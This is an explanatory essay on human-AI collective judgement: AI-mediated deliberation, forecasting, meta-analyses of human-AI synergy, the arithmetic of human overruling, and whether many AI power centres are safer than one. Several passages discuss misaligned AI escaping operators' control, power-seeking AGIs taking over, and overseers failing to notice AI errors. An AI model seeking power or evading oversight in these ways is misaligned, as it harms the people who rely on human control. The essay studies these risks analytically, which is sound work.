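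With the agent, the teams' average error in forecasting winners fell by 25%, and they picked the right winner 76.4% of the time, compared with 60.0% without it. The agent made no significant difference to forecasts of the total number of runs, which the fans were already worse at predicting. In an analysis that combined both kinds of question, the effect on winners fell just short of significance.

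The experiment shows augmentation on one task, but it can't show synergy because it didn't test the AI working alone. A team given a few minutes to search the web before talking would also have been a useful comparison, because the agent contributed new information as well as good timing.

### Finding common ground

Many questions that groups face have no answer that can be checked. People who disagree about lowering the voting age to 16 disagree partly about what matters, and averaging their positions won't settle that. AI can still help them find a statement that most of them would accept.

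The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion. One language model drafts perhaps 32 group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system simulates an election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statements. The members vote on these and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process to produce a revised version.

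Most of the benefit came from the simulated election. Using rankings also prevents people from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, as they might if the system added up the strength of everyone's preferences.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the preference at just over 56%, a moderate lead. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers replicated the findings with a representative sample of people in Britain. The first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their support, but the revised statements gave minority views more weight than that. People may see this as a fault or a useful protection, depending on their view of democracy.

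The Habermas Machine's speed could matter more than the quality of its prose. Tessler and colleagues describe a public consultation in the United States on how to allocate kidneys for transplant. It produced a rule that doctors and patients widely praised, but the process took 20 years. The Habermas Machine wrote its statements in seconds, and a round of deliberation on one question took about 15 minutes.

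Critics doubt that this process is really deliberation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the participants never interact directly, since everything goes through the machine. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the scholar Volpe's objection that a system optimised for consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not treat consensus as the goal of deliberation. A statement that everyone can agree to may also avoid the real dispute.

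Later work has gone in two directions. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes giving people AI representatives that deliberate for them, because however quickly an AI mediator works, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This would allow far more people to take part, but they would then be more like owners of a network of AI agents than members of a group.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) used AI only to prepare people for a group discussion. They put 1,173 Americans into 391 groups of three to discuss policies such as work requirements for Medicaid. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

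The chatbot improved the quality of the later discussion. About 62% of the groups that had used it scored above the median group that had watched the video. This benefit appeared only in groups whose members held opposing views. Written reflection alone had no detectable effect on the discussion, and it left people with slightly more extreme opinions than the video did.

The same language model played the questioner and scored the discussions, which is a weakness, although the researchers checked its scores against another model's and had people check a sample of messages. The scores covered qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. People can argue politely and at length for a false conclusion, so these results don't establish that the groups judged any better.

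### Forecasting with AI and against it

Forecasting is a cleaner test of judgement because everyone eventually learns the answer. By the middle of 2026, the best AI forecasters were close to the best humans on general questions but had not clearly passed them. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes the top systems as "approaching" skilled human forecasters in tournaments about world events. These systems usually add software to an ordinary language model that lets it search for information and combine several answers.

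On some narrower tasks, models were already well ahead of the people they competed with. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), a draft paper, compared human and AI predictions of which live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The human evaluators' rankings correlated with the real outcome at between 0.04 and 0.45, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Several leading models exceeded 0.60, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74.

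Neither crowds nor human-AI teams beat the best AI model on its own. This result, like meta-analyses of human-AI combinations, is evidence against the idea that adding people always helps. The comparison is demanding, though, because it is easier to identify the best forecaster after the results are in than to choose one beforehand. A crowd is useful partly because nobody has to know in advance which member to trust.

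The people in a mixed team also matter. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared 12 teams of three people with 14 similar teams that could use one of four language models. The members' own abilities predicted how well the mixed teams did, but the models' benchmark scores did not. Some participants adopted the model's answer, some used it to check a guess they had already made, and others went back and forth with it. However, only three or four teams used each model, so the experiment would probably have detected only a large difference between the models. People's abilities were also correlated with how they used the model, so the experiment can't show that a less able forecaster would improve by copying a better one's habits.

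The four studies in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), one of them on sports forecasting, support the idea that small groups of language models gain from discussion much as human groups do, even with no people taking part.

But a crowd of models may contain much less variety than it seems. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents on all 104 matches. All four made the same top pick in 92% of them, and their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's. When one agent disagreed with the others, the match was nearly even. Someone who asked all four would have got roughly the bookmakers' opinion each time. When the market was wrong, the agents would mostly have been wrong together, which is a harmless example of correlated failure.

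*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* found a similar pattern in questions from a 2025 tournament, where the strongest ready-made models made highly correlated predictions. A second forecast from the same model therefore added only a fraction of what a different but equally skilled model could add. The best way to use five forecasts was to spread them over four models, including one that the researchers had specially trained, which disagreed with the others more often.

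### Keeping judgements independent

If AI advisers think alike, the people who use them may come to think alike too. Singer and Garzino Demo discuss a warning about "scientific monocultures", in which scientists drift towards the questions and methods that suit AI while believing they are still exploring everything. Their range of ideas then narrows, and the whole community becomes more exposed to the same error. The two authors take this worry seriously but see it as another reason for the diverse AI teams they favour.

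Some evidence suggests that AI draws people's opinions together. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, discussion brought the most extreme members of each group closer by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale when it followed the chatbot, compared with 0.37 when it followed the video. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues arranged participants in networks of 25 and let them revise their statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Networks that were half human and half AI ended up less polarised than all-human or all-AI networks, though the researchers call the finding preliminary. Such convergence may help in a bitter political dispute, but in a group trying to estimate an unknown number, it would remove the variance that protects the group from its members' errors.

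AI doesn't always narrow a group's ideas. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), players tried to guess a hidden word and got a score for how close each guess was in meaning. They could see the best guess from earlier players. Mixed groups of people and AI did better than groups of either alone, and their guesses remained highly diverse. Both the people and the AI agents changed their strategies when they played together. This was only a word game, but it suggests that how a group is arranged matters as much as whether it includes AI.

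The most obvious precaution is to record everyone's judgement before anyone sees the AI's. In the example with a true value of 50, the members could have submitted 40, 55 and 70 and then counted the AI's 58.5 as a fourth estimate. The average would have been about 56 and the squared error about 35. That is worse than ignoring this particular AI, but much better than the 64 that resulted when everyone moved towards its answer.

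*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a rule for combining human and AI judgements, using data from geopolitical forecasting. A simple rule of this kind would accept an answer that a person and an AI had reached separately, and call in another person if they disagreed. Agreement would be much less reassuring if the person had seen the AI's answer first, because it could have influenced theirs. One of the paper's tests used only people who had not seen any model's predictions.

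It can also matter whether the people in a group judge independently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two AI systems argue opposite sides of a scientific or technical question in front of panels of judges. Human panels were most accurate when the judges decided independently and their votes were weighted. Accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. When judges deliberated in panels of similar members, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in an incorrect minority adopted the right one. This happened even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so deliberation may be safer when the members differ.

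AI can also take part without offering answers. The hiring facilitator had no answer to give, and Li and colleagues told their chatbot to stay neutral and tell people to find facts for themselves. These designs give up some of the AI's knowledge to keep the members thinking, and they will give up more as models improve. A group whose AI is much better informed than its members will be tempted to just ask it for the answer, and doing so will probably improve the group's forecasts if the members are right about how good the AI is.

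### From better judgement to safety

A group that judges well still needs the power to act. If a panel of scientists correctly forecasts that a new AI system will escape its operators' control, the forecast can prevent the escape only if the panel can delay the system or persuade someone who can. The panel also has to reach its conclusion in time. Rosenberg's groups needed four or five minutes per question, which is quick for a committee but very slow compared with software that is already running.

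People can also agree on the facts but want different things. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested how to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Their positions on policy did not change. Better conversations could still make violence less likely, but the group would be just as divided over what to do.

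Rosenberg's safety argument doesn't address conflicts between people's values. A system made of people would contain human values, but these include some people's desire for power over others. His accuracy tests used gumballs, puzzles and sport, where everyone in the group wanted the right answer. His team also had 80 people discuss the candidates in a Republican presidential primary, and one candidate ended with significantly more support than the others. But a group can produce a clear favourite without resolving the disagreement between its members. Better forecasts would also help a small faction plan to seize a government.

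## Do people still improve the result when the AI is the stronger partner?

Involving people in a decision slows it down, but a company or an army may still do so if they improve the result. If they make it worse, the first organization to remove them gets faster and better decisions, which makes a hybrid approach hard to sustain. The safety of that approach therefore depends partly on whether people still improve the result when the AI is already better at the task.

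### What the experiments found

Malone argued in *Superminds* for adding computers to human groups, and later helped test the idea on a large scale. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, many of which had several conditions. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, on tasks such as diagnosing patients or forecasting demand.

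The experiments scored performance on different scales, so the researchers converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), with a small correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means the averages differ by 5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

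On average, people with AI did much better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64), but worse than whichever partner was better alone (no synergy, g = −0.23). On the test just described, working with the AI would add 6.4 points to people's average score, and the pair would score 2.3 points below the better partner alone.

When the AI was the stronger partner, a person and an AI working together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), but when people were stronger, the pair did better than either one alone (g = 0.46). One team in the pool used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the pair got 69%, which was still below the AI's 73%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone got 81% and the pair got 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect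 that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative. Two years later, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the review for generative AI, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The researchers registered the inclusion criteria and main analyses in advance. A paper had to be peer-reviewed, be in English, and report an original experiment that measured both people alone and people working with generative AI.

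The agents began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from every paper they accepted. They screened 15,495 titles and abstracts, selected 2,403 papers for full reading and accepted 420. They extracted 1,955 effect sizes from the accepted papers. The researchers' statistical model grouped these by experiment, because multiple results from the same participants are not independent evidence. These figures come from the October 2026 run of the analysis, which updates automatically as new papers appear.

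| | 2024 meta-analysis | AutoAnalysis, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair compared with people alone | g = 0.64 (370 effect sizes) | g = 0.53 (1,955 effect sizes) |
| Pair compared with the better partner | g = −0.23 (370 effect sizes) | g = −0.35 (171 effect sizes) |

The shortfall looks larger in 2026, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap substantially (−0.39 to −0.07 in 2024, −0.52 to −0.18 in 2026), so the evidence doesn't show that it has grown. The pattern persisted after the change to generative AI, in an almost entirely new set of studies. The second row for 2026 is based on only 54 experiments, because fewer than one in ten of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. The other experiments could not show whether people made the result worse than the AI's alone.

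AutoAnalysis also looked for features associated with better results. People gained more from AI when it was the stronger partner, mostly in decision tasks, where they choose between set options. Pairs that divided the work had better results relative to both people alone and the better partner alone. Gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. The researchers tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so they treat these patterns as ideas for new experiments rather than as causes.

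Real differences between the experiments account for over 90% of the variation in the results, so the averages are a poor guide to any one job. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. Among the comparisons with people alone, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions after full reading, but the researchers warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

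As with the Kickstarter forecasts, both papers pick the better partner after the results are in, which slightly favours the baseline when the two partners perform similarly. That can't explain a gap as large as the one in a trial described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians with access to it had a median score of 76%. Physicians without access scored 74%, which was not significantly lower.

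### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose a person can overrule an AI's answers, and that they correct 60% of its errors but wrongly overrule 5% of its right answers. Whether the person improves the result depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| In 10,000 cases | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the person corrects | 600 | 60 |
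| Right answers by the AI | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Right answers the person overrules | 450 | 495 |
| Net change in right answers | +150 | −435 |
| Accuracy with the person | 91.5% | 94.65% |

With the weaker AI, the person adds 1.5 percentage points. With the stronger one, the same person costs about 4.4 points, without having become any less careful. In general, if *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects and *w* the share of its right answers that the person overrules, then:

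change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *w*

This person makes no net difference when the AI is right about 92% of the time. If the AI is right 99% of the time, someone who corrects 60% of its errors improves the result only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about 6 in every 1,000 of its right answers. People might become more reluctant to overrule a machine as it improves, which would help. But the remaining errors may also be harder to spot, in which case people would correct a smaller share of them.

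The calculation counts every mistake as equally bad, which is often wrong where safety is concerned. With the stronger AI, the person prevents 60 errors but raises 495 false alarms, about 8 for each error prevented. That is well worth it if the AI is approving missile launches and a false alarm means an hour's delay, but probably not if it is approving small loans. Having people check rare, irreversible actions is therefore easier to justify than having them review everything an AI does, and most of an organisation's decisions are more like the loans.

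### When disagreement helps

The person in this example corrects and overrules at fixed rates. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive conditions that any human-AI pair must meet to achieve synergy on yes-or-no questions, however its members think. For each case, they record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were each right.

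If the pair always keeps an answer that the person and the AI agree on, its final decision can differ from the AI's only where it sided with the person. The pair therefore beats the AI only if the AI was wrong in more than half of those cases, a condition the researchers call Human Correction. Likewise, the pair beats the person only if the person was wrong in more than half of the cases where the pair sided with the AI, which they call Algorithmic Correction. Meeting both conditions is necessary and sufficient for synergy, where the pair beats both partners. If the AI is more accurate overall, Human Correction alone is enough, because Algorithmic Correction then follows from it.

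Sometimes a human-AI pair rejects an answer that both partners had given. The pair loses points when the shared answer was right and gains points when it replaces a wrong one with the right one. After counting these losses and gains, the pair must still score higher than either partner alone.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven sets of clinical data in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the answer of a real or simulated AI, and then decided. Three of the seven showed synergy. In all three the doctors had been slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with, and in the other four the AI had been more accurate, the same pattern as in the 2024 meta-analysis. Two of the studies show how the balance can tip either way:

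| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% right | 77% right |
| AI alone | 80% right | 73% right |
| AI errors that the doctors put right | 203 of 306 | 1,199 of 2,865 |
| Right AI answers that the doctors rejected | 249 of 1,242 | 424 of 7,715 |
| Doctors with AI | 77% right | 80% right |

The radiologists corrected two-thirds of their AI's errors, while the endoscopists corrected 42%. But the radiologists also rejected a fifth of their AI's correct answers, which left them 3 points below it. The endoscopists rejected only 5.5% and finished 7.3 points above their AI.

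Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that the doctors in these failures lost accuracy mostly by trusting the AI too little. The radiologists kept a wrong diagnosis 238 times when the AI was correct, and abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 21 times. The other three failures look much the same. Campagner and colleagues instead blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. People do rely too heavily on AI in other settings.

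A human-AI pair that knows the AI is better on average still needs a way to identify the cases where the person is better. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to identify these cases automatically. They collected answers from GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online to questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On the test questions, the AI got 68.9% right and a majority vote of the people got 49.9% right. The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have reached only about 78%.

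The actual rule, which sent a question to people when the AI's confidence was low, reached 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points. The gain was small because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The participants were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is a small model that others have since overtaken. Experts would probably have raised the 8.9%, and a stronger model would probably have lowered it.

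The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to 191 questions on which it was least confident, with a short explanation of each answer. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had already answered correctly. On those it got wrong, people improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. This is discouraging for human oversight of AI systems, because an overseer is most needed when the AI is wrong.

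Agreement with an AI can also mislead a person. If a doctor and an AI both read the same scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than if one had read the scan and the other had examined the patient. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who mistakenly treats the AI's view as independent. When less than half of their information overlaps, AI advice always improves the person's decisions. With more overlap, the advice makes decisions worse unless the AI is capable enough, and the capability required rises with the overlap. This is a theoretical result about augmentation, but it gives a reason to pair people with machines that have different information from theirs.

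### Learning when to trust the machine

People may do badly in these experiments because they have too little experience with the AI to know when to overrule it. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. The median number of trials was 30.

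Ten of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback on the correct answers. With feedback, the pair did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (g = −0.17), though neither difference was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers, at g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can find out how reliable they are. Without feedback, people can judge an explanation only by how convincing it sounds.

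This result is hopeful, but the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its credible interval includes zero. None of the studies assigned feedback to some participants and not others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Average scores may also understate what people had learned by the end of a session.

In three studies with data for each trial, people learned to side with a better AI when they had informative signals about it. Someone who learns only this will eventually follow the AI every time, and the pair will do only as well as the AI alone. To do better, people have to learn where the AI fails, and failures become rarer as AI improves. They also need feedback, which requires somebody to know the right answer within a reasonable time. A radiologist can often get this feedback from later surgery, but an official who approves a thirty-year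 energy plan cannot get it soon enough.

### Chess and the temporary lead

Chess players have worked for decades with machines that came to surpass them. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which a player consults a chess program, or engine, during the game. This was close to the contest Vinge had wanted. Later "freestyle" tournaments admitted teams of several people and engines.

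*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) reviews how people and chess engines have played as teams. At first, engines calculated tactics and checked for blunders, while people supplied strategic judgement and long-term plans. Kasparov wrote that people who handled several engines skilfully could make up for being weaker at chess.

Research comparing conventional, mixed and engine-only chess tournaments found that once strong engines took part, ordinary chess ability predicted success less well, and choosing, configuring and tuning the engines mattered more. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between tasks where a combination beats both partners and tasks where the stronger partner does at least as well alone. This boundary moves as either partner improves. Once an engine is far better than a person at choosing moves, the person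 can rarely improve on its choice but can still easily make it worse. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, treats human-computer chess as a passing phase, after which human input became neutral or harmful.

The overruling example shows why such a phase would be temporary. Suppose the person in that example is right 80% of the time alone, and still corrects the AI's wrong answers and overrules its right ones at the same rates as before. The pair then does better than either would alone only while the AI is right between about 57% and 92% of the time. Below that range the person does better alone, and above it the AI does.

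How long the lead lasts depends on how fast the AI crosses that range. According to Margondai and colleagues, where AI systems have overtaken human experts on well-defined tasks, they have repeatedly gone from well below the experts to matching or beating them within one to two years. A profession could hardly redesign its training and procedures around human-AI teams in that time. AI may take much longer to catch up with experts in other kinds of work, since the review also finds that its progress is very uneven across tasks.

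### Goals, context and responsibility

Few important jobs are like chess, where an engine has a fixed goal and can see the whole board. The experiments resemble chess more than they resemble those jobs. About 85% of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis came from tasks with a fixed set of options, and in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The experiments therefore mostly tested an arrangement in which the person and the AI each do the whole task and the person then picks an answer, which leaves the final decision to the weaker partner when the AI is better at the task.

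Dividing the work might suit both partners better, but only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts decided in advance. Those pairs did slightly better than the better partner working alone (g = 0.22), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pairs also did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). That difference was not significant either, but the result was significantly better than for decision tasks. The correlation between divided work and synergy in AutoAnalysis also supports dividing the work, but doesn't show that it causes synergy. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the first study, Vaccaro concludes that organisations should sometimes leave a task entirely to people or entirely to AI.

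People may also know things that the AI doesn't. The psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example is a formula that correctly predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema until he breaks his leg. Anyone who has seen the cast should overrule it. Among the seven clinical studies, the largest gain came from a small study of spinal X-rays. The doctors alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 78%, but together they reached 88%, because each often corrected the other. Xu and colleagues also found one set of questions on which people did about as well as the AI. The questions were about whether someone in a group game was hiding their intentions. The people's majority vote was right on 50 of 60, and the AI was right on 49.

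This is some evidence that people contribute useful context, although a difference of one question is too small to count as a lead. It also isn't clear that the person who has the context should make the decision. Someone could tell the formula's operator about the broken leg, and the next prediction would take it into account. As AI systems gain access to more records, cameras and conversations, people may end up supplying information for decisions that the machine makes better than they do.

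Choosing goals is different because it isn't a matter of accuracy. Margondai and colleagues distinguish deciding what to want from checking whether you got it. A better AI may take over the checking, but it can't show that a town is wrong to want a park rather than a car park. They recommend moving people out of routine production and into specifying tasks, handling exceptions, checking results and taking responsibility for them. Similarly, King says human scientists still do some things better than machines, including finding questions that are important and not merely answerable.

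AutoAnalysis is itself an example, since three researchers chose the question, set the criteria and checked small samples while agents screened thousands of papers. However, nobody has compared its results with what the agents would have produced if they had also chosen the criteria. Margondai and colleagues admit that the shift to these new roles is barely visible in the labour market. They cite a study of 25,000 Danish workers that found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours two years after adoption began. Experiments are also poorly suited to testing the value of human goals, because an experiment has to be scored, and whoever designs the score has already chosen the goal.

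Responsibility is another reason to keep people involved, even if they don't improve the score. According to the 2024 meta-analysis, comparing a human-AI pair with people alone is the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI doesn't share human values. A misaligned AI might get the best score in an experiment and still act against its users in ways the experiment didn't measure. Keeping a person as a safeguard could justify some loss of accuracy, but only if the person would notice the problem and could act on it. The results of Xu and colleagues give little confidence that the person would notice.

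Setting goals and taking responsibility would keep some people employed, but perhaps not many, since one person can instruct a thousand agents. These roles also don't distinguish a hybrid from a single general AI, whose operator would also set its goals and be responsible for what it did. A strict hybrid needs people whose judgement shapes the work as it happens, which is where they can add least when the AI is stronger.

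## Why might many centres of power be safer than one, and what speaks for one?

If people add little to the decisions of a stronger AI, a path with many centres of power needs another source of safety. Its supporters usually argue that when many parties have powerful AI, the others can notice and resist whatever one of them does wrong. Opponents reply that every additional system is another that could go wrong. Each side is right about some dangers, so whether many centres are safer than one depends on the danger.

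### Naam's case for plural AI

In a July 2026 essay, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam described two visions of a safe future. In the "Singleton" vision, trustworthy people build one superintelligence, and everyone's safety depends on how well they designed it. In the "Plural" vision, almost everyone has access to powerful AI, and safety comes from many people and systems being able to limit one another and recover from failures. Naam prefers the plural vision, though he expects it to include accidents and malicious use, and he compares its messiness to a democracy's.

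With many centres of power, one party's error need not be final. If a single AI managed all the world's farming and chose the wrong seed, every harvest would fail in the same year. With several independent systems, some harvests would survive, and comparing them with the failed ones would reveal the mistake. Rivals also have a reason to expose abuse, since a company can win customers by showing that a competitor's model is unsafe. As long as power stays spread out, no small group can decide everyone's future.

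Naam argues from history that plural societies have proved more resilient and have done more for people's freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He thinks fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments with unproven assumptions. He therefore argues that those who want a singleton must provide extremely strong evidence for it.

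In *Plural AI*, a November interview, Naam (2026) grouped AI with the printing press and the internet rather than with nuclear weapons. He read out a 1501 papal bull in which Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and insisted on full control of the presses. Naam thought the pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world, because Martin Luther soon used the presses to break the Church's monopoly.

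But a printing press can't choose what to print or carry out the plans in a book. How far AI resembles one depends on what it can do without people. Naam would reconsider his view if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This condition is unusually clear, but it leaves out the case in which a few people could cause extinction with a model's help. His standard of evidence may also be impossible to meet in time, since the clearest proof that a model could cause extinction would be the disaster itself.

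Naam considers competition between several companies with closed models much less risky than a single dominant laboratory. He thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would add further protection. This is a good argument against a commercial monopoly. However, customers who can quickly change supplier can only punish bad service, which would not be enough to stop a company from using its own data centres to seize power.

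Naam also makes a more practical argument from cybersecurity, that broad access lets people secure their own systems. He expects defenders of software to have the advantage in the long run, but attacks to get worse first, because attackers adapt faster than defenders deploy their tools. Events in the autumn of 2026 were consistent with his prediction that attacks would get worse first. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes how frontier AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. Some people called this series of disclosures "Black October". That November, Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026) mentioned outages at organisations from Microsoft to the US National Security Agency as AI found flaws faster than people could fix them.

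The optimistic half is still a forecast, and it may hold only for software, because nobody can update a billion immune systems overnight the way a company can patch a billion computers.

### Ten gambles or one

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a more exact argument that doesn't rely on history. They suppose that every new AGI seeks power and has a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. If one AGI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AGIs survives, about 10% of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates. They think humanity is more likely to survive with those advocates than by relying on one system. Most of the paper models how likely one system is to defeat its rivals, given how long attack and defence take and how far the rivals lag behind.

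They also think that people might keep some influence even if most of the systems were misaligned, by joining a coalition as small states do. But small states usually bring something to a coalition, such as a port or a vote, and it isn't obvious what people would bring to a coalition of superintelligences.

The main argument for many centres of power resembles an investor's reason for buying shares in ten companies instead of one. The investor takes less risk by getting roughly the average of the ten results, but people's survival may not depend on how the average system behaves.

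Suppose ten systems each have a 10% chance of being aligned, and one aligned system is enough to protect people from the rest. If the systems succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten are misaligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That leaves about a 65% chance that at least one is aligned, compared with 10% for a single system.

Now suppose there is an 80% chance that either all ten are aligned or none is, perhaps because their developers used the same training method. The chance of at least one protector becomes 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 65%, or 21%. This is still about twice the chance with one system, but most of the benefit of having ten is gone.

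Under the opposite assumption, a single misaligned system is enough for disaster. If each system is now 90% likely to be aligned, one system gives people a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, while ten independent systems give them only 35%. Here it helps if the ten systems tend to succeed or fail together. That raises the chance to 79%, because there are fewer separate opportunities for disaster.

| What people need in a world of ten systems | Chance that each is aligned | One system alone | Ten independent systems | Ten with an 80% chance of a shared fate |
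|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned | 10% | 10% | 65% | 21% |
| At least three aligned | 10% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| A majority aligned | 90% | 90% | 99.8% | 92% |
| All ten aligned | 90% | 90% | 35% | 79% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that people may survive if a "critical mass" of AI systems is aligned, and that the odds depend heavily on how large that mass must be. Having ten systems is slightly worse than having one if three of the ten must be aligned, but much better if a majority can hold the rest in check and each system is probably aligned.

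With more systems, the outcome depends less on luck. If 1,000 independent systems each had a 10% chance of being aligned, about 100 would be, and fewer than 50 or more than 200 would be extremely unlikely. People would almost certainly be safe if 50 aligned systems were enough to protect them, but almost certainly not if they needed 200. Adding systems therefore helps only if the aligned minority is strong enough.

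The answer depends on whether the best or the worst AI system decides the outcome, which varies by catastrophe. A misaligned AI trying to take over, or a politician using AI to seize power, has to overcome every system willing and able to resist, so a few good systems may be enough. Someone who wants to release an engineered virus needs only one system that will help, and the refusal of the others is no protection unless they can detect the plot or stop the outbreak. In a war, AI systems that each serve their owners faithfully could still fight one another if the owners were enemies.

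Some supporters of decentralised AI seem to accept that it has to meet a harder standard. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades developing an alternative to the large companies' systems, distinguishes two senses of alignment. An AI is aligned in the warm sense if it shares people's goals, and in the cold sense if it never does anything horrible to them. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel thinks that people need only the cold sense to avoid catastrophe, but that in a decentralised world a whole population of AGIs would have to meet this standard. It is lower than full alignment, but each additional system that has to meet it makes failure more likely. Goertzel says decentralisation rules out some failures and leaves room for others.

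### Models that make the same mistakes

The 80% chance of a shared fate was invented, but AI models do tend to fail together. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian AI research organisation Gradient Institute, reports a study that compared the errors of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a benchmark question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time.

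The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which rival companies and governments would be most likely to use. It persisted between models with different architectures and from different companies. Buying from several suppliers may therefore protect them less than it seems to. Similarly, the four AI agents that forecast the 2026 World Cup mostly chose the same teams.

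Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a misleading question can lead any reasoner to the same error. The study also measured wrong answers, not misaligned aims, and two models may misread the same table without sharing an aim such as gaining power. But if models make the same mistakes because they were trained on similar data with similar methods, their aims could plausibly have similar faults too.

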